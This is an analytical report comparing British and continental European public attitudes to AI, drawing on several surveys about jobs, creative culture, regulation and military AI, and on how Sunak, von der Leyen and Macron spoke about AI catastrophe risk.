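Britain is above the four-country average on every question in the table. It is also 11 points above a wider group of countries in Mandate's survey. Britain's lead averages about six points across two of the AI Monitor's questions, one question from each of the other three surveys in the table, and Mandate's question. This is a rough figure because the questions aren't interchangeable and some of them overlap.

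The best guess seems to be that Britons are five to ten points more negative than continental Europeans on a typical question about AI, with a real chance that the gap is smaller. Pew, which has the best samples, found almost no gap, but it did its interviews in early 2025. The British mood has worsened since then, although excitement has fallen in France and Germany too. YouGov and Mandate asked fairly plain questions about whether AI does good or harm, and both found gaps of around ten points. The 17-point gap in nervousness probably overstates the difference, because much may depend on that one word.

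The evidence that Britons are more negative is much stronger for some comparisons than others. Poles were less negative than Britons in Ipsos' two surveys, in YouGov's and in Pew's, though by only two points in Pew's. The French mood is similar to the British one, and which public is more negative depends on the question.

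## What lies behind the more negative British mood?

Britons differ from continental Europeans most over what AI is doing to jobs and creative work. These are ordinary economic and cultural worries, so the gloomier British mood is weak evidence that Britons are more afraid of extinction from AI. Several explanations for why Britons worry more about jobs and creative work fit some of the figures, but there is little evidence so far that any of them is the cause.

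### Seventeen areas of life

In its nine-country survey of August 2025, YouGov asked whether AI had had a positive impact, a negative impact or no real impact on each of 17 areas of life. The table gives the lowest and highest net scores for seven of them.

| Area | Lowest net score | Highest net score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job security | −56 (Britain) | +10 (Spain) | 66 points |
| Creative culture | −25 (Britain) | +30 (Spain) | 55 points |
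| Fighting crime | +2 | +39 (Germany) | 37 points |
| Convenience in daily life | +17 | +52 | 35 points |
| Convenience at work | +15 | +50 | 35 points |
| Transport | +8 | +43 (Germany) | 35 points |
| Healthcare and medicine | +21 | +50 | 29 points |

All nine publics thought AI had been good for healthcare but bad for news, democracy, international peace, dating and the oldest generations. Much of the disagreement over crime and transport comes from the Germans, who were unusually positive. Without them, the range would shrink to 12 points for crime and 18 for transport.

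The British score for job security is far below those of Spain and Italy (+6). But it is odd that Spaniards and Italians would think AI had been good for job security, because in the same survey at least 45% of people in every country expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, and no more than 14% expected the opposite.

The difference may be due to translation. The Spanish *seguridad laboral* and the Italian *sicurezza sul lavoro* look like "job security" but usually mean safety at work. If YouGov's translators used those phrases, some Spanish and Italian respondents may have been thinking of robots doing dangerous tasks. They may also have thought that AI had done little damage to jobs so far, since the question was about the past.

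The gap is smaller on questions that avoid the phrase. In Britain, 66% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. Britain tied with Australia for the highest share, but the largest gap between Britain and any continental country was 21 points. Between 33% and 36% of people in the English-speaking countries were worried about their future careers, compared with 21% to 28% in the continental ones. Among people aged 18 to 29, the ranges were 40% to 49% in the English-speaking countries and 23% to 38% in the continental ones. So the British seem more pessimistic about jobs, but by much less than the 60-odd points between the British and southern European net scores.

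Translation is less likely to explain the gap on creative culture, where Italy's net score was +17. The American version of YouGov's questionnaire gave examples, including art, music, film and games, which make the term harder to misread. Britons were also more negative about AI's effect on creative culture than Americans, another English-speaking public, whose net score was −10. The worry about creativity isn't new, since the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills came second on the British government's list of AI risks in 2023.

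British opinion also varies a lot from one use of AI to another, which suggests that people don't simply dislike AI. In a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses. In people's view, benefits outweighed concerns for cancer detection from scans, police facial recognition, chatbots such as ChatGPT and loan assessments. Concerns were greater for care robots, welfare decisions, mental health chatbots and driverless cars. People on low incomes were more concerned about all eight.

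### What Britons fear about AI

Opinium surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Of these, 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI, including 14% who strongly agreed. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. Yet 43% expected to use AI in the future and 26% did not, so quite a few people probably expect to use something they would rather avoid.

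Most of the other questions were about work. The economic impact of job losses caused by AI worried 69% of respondents. When asked to choose between two predictions, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created and lead to widespread unemployment, and 17% thought it would create at least as many as it eliminated. The rest didn't know.

About one in five (22%) thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Another 31% expected job losses without unrest, 16% thought new jobs would appear fast enough to avoid major disruption, and 31% didn't know. Among people who gave an opinion, nearly a third expected unrest. That is a serious fear about society, but it is very different from expecting human extinction.

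Part of the worry is about who will gain from AI. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 65% of the public expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and just 7% thought society would share them fairly. But most workers (55%) were not worried that AI would replace them in their own job, while 38% were.

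King's College London designed its study to examine work, so the results can't show that Britons worry about unemployment instead of extinction. The 17 areas YouGov asked about didn't include human survival either. The two surveys do show plenty of fear of AI in Britain that can be explained without the prospect of extinction.

### The same divides in eight countries

The social divides over AI look mostly the same in Britain as on the Continent, which suggests that nothing peculiar to Britain is frightening particular groups of people. In spring 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 11,000 adults in Britain, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria and Spain for a study led by Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter. The university's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports that about a third of people saw generative AI as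 an opportunity for their job security, a third as a threat and a third as both.

In every country, people over 30 were more likely than younger people to see a threat, and in most countries women were more likely than men to see one. People who identified as working class and people who didn't use generative AI also tended to see a threat more often. In the UK, 58% of working-class respondents saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who considered themselves middle or upper class. Stoeckel pointed out that the same divides appeared despite large differences in wages, labour markets and welfare systems.

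In the UK, 41% of women and 34% of men, or about 38% overall, saw AI purely as a threat to their job security. The German figure was 26%, according to the University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*. The UK was therefore about 12 points above Germany, but only about five points above the eight-country average.

The study is evidence against the idea that the gap comes from one unusually anxious section of British society. It doesn't rule out national influences such as the news or the state of the economy, because these could make everyone a little more worried without changing the differences between groups.

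### Does Britain have more jobs at risk?

Britons may be more worried about AI because more of their jobs are at risk. Britain has a large service sector, and AI can do more of the work in an office than on a building site. King's College London cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that 70% of UK workers are in jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance.

Few of them seem to know about this exposure. When the researchers asked the public to guess the figure, the median answer was 35%. British workers also don't seem especially worried about their current jobs, as they probably would be if they sensed the danger at their own workplaces. In August 2025, YouGov found that only 16% to 27% of workers were worried in each of the nine countries it surveyed, and the English-speaking countries were spread fairly evenly through the ranking. CESSDA, a network of European social science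 data archives, reports that roughly 40% of people in a European survey believed AI put their jobs at risk. That survey asked a different question, but it suggests that many people on the continent are worried too.

The article in Social Europe on Mandate's survey suggests that AI is easier to embrace on the continent because job losses attributed to it have not yet begun there. In Britain, 22% of the employers in the King's College London study said they had already cut jobs or reduced hiring because of AI. Nearly half of the British public knew that entry-level vacancies had fallen since 2022, but only 10% named AI as the main reason. Job losses also do not easily explain why Britons were already 17 points more nervous than continental Europeans in the 2023 Ipsos survey, when few employers could have replaced workers with chatbots.

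A broader version of the argument is that people in rich countries have more to fear from AI. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that in Ipsos polling, people in every country with a GDP per person below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks. A separate study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries also found less optimism about AI's economic impact in more developed countries. This may help explain why Indians are more hopeful than Britons, but not why Danes are, since Denmark is richer than Britain.

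### Do Britons worry because they use AI less?

The next table compares the mood in six countries with some possible explanations for it. The last column shows the net score for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The other figures come from *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* (English, Posthofen and colleagues), YouGov's regular European poll, and Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

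| Country | Use AI weekly in personal life | Approve of the government | Trust own country to regulate AI | Have heard a lot about AI | Benefits minus risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23% | 12% | 57% | 41% | −3 |
| France | About 26% | 10% | 47% | 52% | +4 |
| Germany | – | 21% | 70% | 51% | +11 |
| Italy | 35% | 25% | 37% | 45% | +14 |
| Denmark | – | 33% | – | – | +28 |
| Spain | 41% | 30% | 55% | 30% | +31 |

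People are generally happier with AI in countries where more of them use it. Across the ten countries with figures for both, the correlation between weekly use and the net score for AI's effect on society is about 0.6. With only ten countries, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 7% of the time. The relationship is also loose. In both the United States and Canada, 37% used AI weekly, but the net score was −23 in the United States and −2 in Canada.

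Individuals show a similar pattern. Among the 1,061 people in the British part of Stoeckel's study, use of generative AI was the factor most strongly linked to their views. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* reports that 18% of frequent users saw AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 49% of people who never used it.

Trying AI may make people less worried about it, but at least some people use it less because they are worried. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), a survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026, 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used. The most common reason was concern about privacy and security (29%). The youngest adults were more likely than older generations both to use AI regularly and to limit their use, so familiarity doesn't remove every worry.

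Even if using AI did reassure people, it probably wouldn't close the gap. In Stoeckel's study, 48% of British non-users and 21% of users saw a threat. In Mandate's survey, 37% of Britons and 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week. If British use rose by those 28 points and every new user became as relaxed as existing ones, the share seeing a threat would fall by about eight points (28% of 27), from 38% to 30%, which is still above the German figure. The two surveys define use differently, so this estimate is rough, but it is more likely to overstate the fall than understate it because it attributes the whole difference between users and non-users to use.

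In Hungary, 29% of non-users and 16% of users saw a threat, so Britons were more worried than Hungarians in both groups. A different mix of users and non-users can't explain that.

### Do Britons distrust their government more?

People who don't trust their government might expect it to mishandle AI. On this explanation, the table gives two contradictory answers.

Across the six countries, the correlation between approval of the government and the mood is 0.94. Britain and France are at the bottom on both measures, and Spain and Denmark are at the top. On this evidence alone, low trust would look like the best available explanation.

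Trust in the country's ability to regulate AI has almost no correlation with the same measure of mood in the five countries with figures, although it ought to matter more because it is about AI. This trust is also fairly common in Britain, at 57%. That is slightly above the 25-country median of 55% reported in Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), and about six points above the average for the nine continental countries surveyed.

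In Pew's data, countries where people are less trusting tend to be more concerned about AI. The correlation across the ten European countries is about −0.8, although much of it comes from Greece and Italy, which have the least trust and the most concern. Distrust may therefore help explain why Greeks are more worried than Germans. But if it explained the difference between Britain and the continent, Britons would be slightly less concerned than average, whereas they are slightly more concerned.

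The near-perfect correlation with government approval is probably due to the small number of countries. Anything that Spain and Denmark have and Britain and France lack would produce a similar correlation, whether or not it affected opinions about AI. It is also possible that people unhappy with the state of their country give gloomy answers about both the government and AI.

A comparison of voters within the United States gives no sign that approving of the government makes people like AI. Trump voters presumably approved of the government much more than Harris voters did in August 2025, but 45% of them were negative about AI, compared with 37% of Harris voters. Similar shares were positive (29% and 26%). American parties also differ in many other ways that could affect these figures.

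### English-language news and undecided Europeans

Britons share a language, and therefore a lot of news and entertainment, with Americans, Canadians and Australians. In the August 2025 survey, people in these four countries gave similar answers about AI's benefits and risks, although their governments and economies differ. This similarity is the main evidence for the media explanation, but it is circumstantial.

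There is also some evidence against it. By late 2025, Canadians had a far better opinion of AI's effect on society than Britons did, with a score of −2. Danes, many of whom read and watch a lot in English, are among the Europeans most positive about AI. The amount of coverage doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since more people in France and Germany than in Britain told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. How alarming the coverage is may matter, but none of these surveys measured that. Canada would be a good place to study this, because pollsters could compare French and English speakers under the same federal government.

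The last explanation, suggested by Mandate's survey, is that many continental Europeans have not yet formed a view. This would make the gap partly temporary. English and colleagues similarly suggest that pessimism in English-speaking countries could be an early warning of what EU societies will experience later.

However, when YouGov asked about risks and benefits, Britons were about as likely to take a side as the French, Germans and Italians. In the Ipsos surveys, Britain's lead in nervousness was the same in 2026 as in 2023, and the gap in excitement had grown. Both gaps should be closing by now if continental opinion were gradually following British opinion.

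General gloom about the country may be a better explanation. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) notes that excitement about AI seems to go with people's economic outlook, and in spring 2026 Britons were 14 points more likely than EU citizens to say their national economy was in a bad state. This evidence also rests on comparing countries, so it has the same weaknesses as the other comparisons. Economic gloom would explain why Britons are so pessimistic about jobs, but it's harder to see why it would make them the most negative of nine publics about AI in art, music and film.

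## Who wants stricter rules on AI?

Most people in every country surveyed would rather have effective regulation of AI than let companies develop it freely. Support for regulation is highest in Britain, where it exceeds the average of seven EU countries by between 10 and 18 points. This gap probably comes more from distrust of AI and a general willingness to regulate technology companies than from fear of catastrophe.

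### Regulation or free development?

In late 2025 YouGov asked people in 11 countries to choose between two priorities for AI. One was for governments to put "effective regulations in place, even if this slows down the development of AI". The other was for new technology to be "developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated". English and colleagues give figures for six of the countries, and the last two columns here are calculated from them.

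| Country | Effective regulation | Free development | Chose neither | Regulation, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% | 88% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 25% | 73% |

Majorities in Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland also chose regulation. YouGov gives only a range for the last four, but their figures must lie between 59% and 73%, because support within the EU was lowest in Romania and Germany and highest in Spain. The average for the seven EU countries is therefore between 60% and 68%. Britain's lead over that average is at least ten points, which is too big to be sampling error.

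Undecided people explain only a little of the difference between countries. Excluding them shrinks Britain's gap with Germany from 19 points to 15 but widens its gap with Spain from 5 points to 9.

The British figure also looks stable. On 19 February 2026, YouGov (2026) seems to have put the same choice to 4,668 adults in Great Britain, and their answers split 79%, 8% and 13%. If those are the shares for regulation, free development and "don't know", each is within a point of the earlier result. Between the two polls, there was a scandal over sexualised images that people made with Grok, the AI model on the social network X.

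The wording favours regulation, though. Few people would say they wanted ineffective rules, and the stated drawback of free development is just less regulation. The choice also doesn't mention current law, so some of the 78% who put regulation first may be happy with existing rules and not want new ones.

### A different trade-off

Ipsos (2026) got a very different result in its survey for Google that autumn. It asked people whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, or to protect industries that AI might affect through regulation. Stanford HAI published the results by country:

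| Country | Advance science and medicine | Protect industries through regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 52% | 48% |
| Britain | 54% | 46% |
| Spain | 54% | 46% |
| Belgium | 62% | 38% |
| Germany | 63% | 37% |
| France | 65% | 35% |
| Poland | 67% | 33% |

Support for regulation in Britain was 32 points lower than on YouGov's question. That isn't surprising, because Google's question made people choose between regulation and medical progress, and described the purpose of regulation as protecting industries. People who want rules to keep AI safe may not care much about shielding companies from competition. Google sells AI and so had an interest in the answer, but this gives more reason to doubt the level of support than to doubt the differences between countries.

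Those differences partly match YouGov's. Britain and Spain are again well ahead of Germany, and Britain is about six points above the average of the six continental countries. But its lead is smaller than on YouGov's question, and Italy is level with Britain or slightly ahead. Wording can also raise the level of support. In the Eurobarometer survey of early 2026, 80% of EU citizens preferred careful regulation, more than YouGov found in any EU country and slightly more than it found in Britain.

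The countries differ little when a question mentions no drawback to a rule. In its AI Monitor, Ipsos (2025) asked whether products and services that use AI should have to disclose it. In Britain 82% agreed, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Spain was the lowest of these at 72%, although Spaniards were among the keenest on regulation in YouGov's poll. British agreement rose to 85% in Ipsos's 2026 survey.

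### Do Britons want more rules because they have fewer?

Britain had no general AI statute when YouGov asked its question. Regulators applied existing laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. The Labour government had said in 2024 that it would seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill.

The EU had the AI Act, but only part of it applied. The bans on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2025, and the duties on makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, since August 2025. The more extensive duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of these until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028.

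Britons may have asked for more regulation partly because they had less of it, but existing law doesn't explain all the differences between countries. Australia and the United States fit the pattern, since neither had a general national AI law and both publics were keen on regulation. But Spaniards live under the same Act as Germans and Romanians, and they were 14 points keener than Germans and 18 points keener than Romanians. Spain is much closer to Britain than to Germany on this question.

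Australia and the United States are also weaker evidence than they seem. People in English-speaking countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI in general, which could make them want stricter rules whatever laws they already have.

Social media is a useful comparison because Britain does have a major law on it. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Yet English and colleagues report that 61% of Britons still thought social media regulation was too relaxed, while 17% thought it was about right and 5% too tight. The French figures were almost the same (63%, 17% and 6%). In Poland and Romania, only 27% in each country wanted tighter rules, although the EU's Digital Services Act applies there as it does in France.

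People who already have an AI law evidently still ask for a stricter one, and people under the same law can want very different things. Most respondents probably don't know what the law says, and they can hardly be expected to compare British and European rules before answering a poll. Even English and colleagues, in a paper that came out more than a year after the EU's AI Act entered into force, describe the EU as "in the middle of crafting" its AI legislation.

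Britons may be more willing to regulate technology companies in general. YouGov also asked whether people's own governments, or the EU, should enforce rules on large technology companies even if that might annoy Donald Trump, or enforce them less strictly to improve relations with him.

| Country | Enforce the rules | Ease off |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 75% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 10% |
| Spain | 65% | 18% |
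| Germany | 64% | 11% |
| France | 53% | 17% |
| Italy | 53% | 15% |
| Romania | 43% | 29% |

Britain leads the average of the six EU countries by 17 points, similar to its lead on AI. This question is about enforcing rules, so a lack of rules can't easily explain the British answer. Trump's unpopularity must account for part of it, as English and colleagues point out, and his popularity may vary among these countries.

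But Britons aren't always the most supportive of stricter rules. When YouGov asked about banning political advertising on social media, net support was +43 in Spain, +33 in Britain, +27 in France and +26 in Poland. In Italy, Romania and the Netherlands, supporters and opponents were about equal. Within Britain, net support ranged from +42 among Green voters to +19 among Reform UK supporters.

### Does the question just measure distrust of AI?

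Another possibility is that people choose "regulation" to express a dislike of AI. There is some evidence for this. Across the six countries with figures for both, support for regulation tends to be higher where people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The correlation between support for regulation and the net score for AI's effect is about −0.5, or about −0.8 without Spain. Both figures come from very few countries, and chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.5 among six.

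Spaniards are the most positive about AI in YouGov's surveys, yet 73% of them put regulation first. In 2025 Ipsos also found that 50% of Spaniards trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 33% of Britons, 31% of the French and 41% of Germans.

Dislike of AI can't explain most of the support within Britain either. In August 2025, 31% of Britons thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Even if all of them were among the 78% who chose regulation a few months later, at least 47% of adults chose it without holding that view, assuming opinion didn't change much in between. In Spain, the same calculation gives at least 55%.

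Most people who want AI regulated therefore seem to accept the technology itself. General distrust of AI explains the gap between Britain and Germany better than it explains the large majorities in both countries.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

People can want AI regulated without trusting those who would write the rules. Two pollsters asked about this trust in spring 2025 and got very different results for Britain. Pew Research Center (2025) asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", and its figures combine "a lot of trust" and "some trust". Ipsos asked whether people agreed that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

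| Country | Own country (Pew) | EU (Pew) | United States (Pew) | China (Pew) | Own government (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% | 49% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 35% | 25% | 48% |
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 56% | 43% | 33% |
| Spain | 55% | 61% | 34% | 31% | 55% |
| Sweden | 55% | 54% | 25% | 15% | 46% |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% | 61% |
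| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% | 42% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% | 50% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% | – |

Britons are the third most trusting of the ten European publics in Pew's survey but the second least trusting of the nine in Ipsos's, behind even the French and the Italians. Across the nine countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two measures of domestic trust is almost zero.

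The most likely explanation is that one question asked about "your country" and the other about "the government". A country includes its courts, regulators and civil servants, whereas "the government" may make people think of the politicians in charge. British ministers were unpopular in 2025, so people would express less trust when asked about them. The same gap appears in Hungary, where 56% trust the country and 33% trust the government.

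That doesn't explain Italy or Poland, where people trusted the government more than the country. The answer options may also have mattered, because "some trust" is a low bar, and so may the survey method, because Pew interviewed by telephone while Ipsos used online panels. How much each difference contributed is unclear. Reputable surveys therefore support both the claim that Britons trust their regulators and the claim that they don't.

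Britons trust the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trust their own country, even though Britain left the EU in 2020 and Parliament has no say over the AI Act. Trust in the EU on AI is higher in Britain than in five of the nine member states surveyed, including France (by nine points) and Italy (by 14). So the British preference for regulation doesn't look like a rejection of the European approach. However, Pew Research Center found that trust varied with politics and education. Among Britons with a favourable view of Reform UK, 46% trusted the EU on AI, compared with 63% of those with an unfavourable view. The figures were 49% for Britons without a postsecondary education and 67% for those with one.

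Trust in regulation is also higher among people who are enthusiastic about AI. Of Britons who were more excited than concerned about AI, 67% trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 47% of those who were more concerned. The gap was 22 points in Germany and 28 in France. The people who most want protection from AI may well be the least confident that anyone will provide it.

In the Ipsos survey, 48% of Britons disagreed that they trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly. If 78% of the same public wanted regulation to come first, at least 26% of adults must hold both views. They might welcome a new law but be disappointed by how it works in practice, especially if ministers could change the rules at will.

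### Rules against catastrophe

None of these questions covered rules meant to prevent catastrophe, but campaigners have paid for polls that do. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems. TIME reported that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them, and 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

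These are large majorities, and a ban on smarter-than-human AI goes far beyond anything in the AI Act. The 27-point drop from the first proposal to the second shows that many people wanted companies to build AI safely rather than stop. But the two proposals may not differ much in practice. If nobody knows how to prove that a system smarter than humans is safe, a strict requirement for proof would amount to a ban, and people who supported only one of the proposals may not have considered this.

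ControlAI's role is a reason for some caution. A campaign group decides which proposals to test, and neither of these mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI. The Google survey shows how much mentioning such a drawback can matter. YouGov chose the sample in its usual way, though, so there's no reason to think the respondents were unusual.

Some people may also support a ban because they dislike the idea of machines outperforming people or worry about their jobs. The 60% figure is good evidence that Britons are open to drastic rules, but the poll covered only Britain, so it can't show whether they are more open to such rules than the French or the Germans.

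### Where do people want human control?

The best comparison across countries of views on rules about human control comes from a survey on military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on online interviews that Ipsos conducted in early 2026 with 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results later. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and how far they agreed with various statements, also from 1 to 7. The table gives average scores for three of the uses and two of the statements in the six European countries.

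| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI suggests attack options | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 | 5.60 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 | 5.54 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 | 5.65 |
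| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 | 5.03 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 | 4.85 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 | 5.40 |

All six publics strongly agree with the principle of human control, that a machine should never make life-and-death decisions alone. Their highest and lowest averages are less than a tenth of a point apart. If Britons had a special fear of losing control to machines, one would expect their average to stand out.

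Britons do stand out on particular weapons. Their average for a fully autonomous system is the lowest of the nine countries, which include the United States, China and Taiwan, and the only one below 4, the middle of the scale. It is 0.26 below Germany's, a small difference but larger than chance would usually produce, and almost a full point below Spain's.

Britain ranks last partly because Britons are less keen on military AI in general. They were also less keen than most on AI that only suggests attack options. Taking the human out of the decision lowered the average by another 0.56 in Britain, 0.65 in Germany and 0.25 in Spain, so Germans reacted to the loss of human control at least as strongly as Britons did.

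People also apply the principle less strictly than they state it. Spaniards gave an average of 6.09 to the statement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, but 4.87 to a system that does so. The question called it a "defence system", which may have made it sound more acceptable. Jungherr and colleagues suspect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. Similarly, many people who tell pollsters that nobody should build a machine smarter than humans might accept one if it were described in a reassuring way.

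The last column gives new evidence on fear of catastrophe, and it shows that the French were as worried as the British. The Germans and Italians appear much less worried, but their translations made the statement harder to agree with. The German version says that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat, where the English says it "could" pose one. The Italian version refers to threats to human survival, which is more explicit than "existential". The French, Spanish and Finnish versions are closer to the English, and the British average is only 0.07 points above the average for those three countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

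"Existential threats" is also a vague phrase, and some respondents may have taken it to mean very serious threats. The statement is about *unchecked* development, so people can agree with it and still expect governments to step in.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI, including job losses and existential threats, were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected them to be less supportive. After allowing for people's other opinions, support was about 0.1 points higher for each extra point of perceived risk. One possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous don't want to leave it to rival countries. Another is that people who rate the risks highly may simply be those who think AI will matter a great deal.

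The effect is small, and supporting a weapon doesn't mean opposing regulation. But it is a good reason not to assume that the most frightened publics will demand the strictest limits. Nationality also matters less than one might think. Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

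## Did leaders' talk of AI catastrophe follow public opinion?

Leaders' talk of AI catastrophe probably did not follow public opinion, at least at the start. British officials were writing about AI that might not share human aims at a time when 5% to 7% of Britons saw AI as a likely cause of extinction. In 2023 the president of the European Commission quoted a warning about extinction that the British prime minister later quoted too. Both leaders seem to have been responding mainly to scientists and AI companies.

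### The same sentence in Strasbourg and London

Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, six days before the best-known warning of AI catastrophe came out. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In that warning, the Center for AI Safety stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sunak shared the statement online and said he wanted worried people "to be reassured", STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

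Sunak stayed cautious over the next few weeks. In Washington on 7 June, he said he wouldn't go in for "scaremongering", but that people would "rightly be worried" when AI's own creators compared it to nuclear war (McGrath, 2023, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*). The day before, his technology minister, Paul Scully, had warned against focusing only on a "Terminator-style scenario". When Sunak was asked directly later in June whether he believed there was an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

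Sunak's fullest statement was a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he read out the extinction statement and said that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen. City AM's *No10* quotes an official paper for the summit which found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, though experts in the Government Office for Science also thought one "highly unlikely". To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace people's countermeasures and avoid being switched off.

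Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, had quoted the extinction statement word for word six weeks earlier, on 13 September. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), she told the European Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats" and spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology. She didn't mention experts who disagreed or tell people not to lose sleep over the risk, so her passage is, if anything, more alarming than Sunak's. Both leaders proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate science.

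Sunak said more about catastrophe than von der Leyen but was less keen on legislation. His whole speech was about AI, while she spent a few minutes on it in a long speech about the climate, farming, migration and Ukraine. Von der Leyen wanted the EU to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood, and he announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models.

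*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which governments agreed a week later, also mixes the two approaches. It covers human rights, fairness, bias and privacy before "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and AI that people can't control. The words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear. The EU and 28 countries signed up, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands.

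Signatures are weak evidence of what each government believed, because diplomats choose wording that everybody can accept and this text leaves countries free to regulate as they choose. Von der Leyen's speech is better evidence, because she chose to quote the extinction statement.

### Both sides change the subject

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, addressed an AI summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to the official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he celebrated €109 billion of investment, offered data centres French nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and promised simpler rules. He also promised to protect copyright and children, but he said nothing about extinction or loss of control.

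The contrast between this speech and Sunak's is weak evidence that the French and British see AI quite differently. Macron was speaking to investors, and he told them he would discuss regulation with other heads of government the next day. The two speeches were also 15 months apart, and the British government had changed its message in the meantime.

Four days after Macron spoke, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Biological weapons could cause a catastrophe, but the announcement doesn't mention extinction or AI escaping human control, and much of it is about economic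 growth and a new agreement with Anthropic.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the beginning. If they were right, the government mostly changed how it described the problem, which is a reason not to read too much into how leaders talk about AI. In February 2025 both governments were promoting AI as a source of growth, and the British government also talked about national security.

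### Who moved first?

There are three plausible accounts of how leaders' talk and public fear are connected. Leaders may have responded to public fear. Leaders and the media may have created it. Or leaders may have acted on expert advice while most of the public paid little attention. Each implies a different order of events, so the dates matter:

| Date | What leaders and experts did | What YouGov found in Britain |
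|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | 5% chose AI from a list of likely causes of extinction |
| September 2021 | British government promised to take very advanced AI seriously | |
| January 2022 | | 7% chose AI |
| March 2023 | Over 1,000 researchers and technologists called for a pause in AI development | |
| May 2023 | | 17% thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak discussed "existential threats" with AI companies | |
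| 30 May 2023 | Experts published the extinction statement | |
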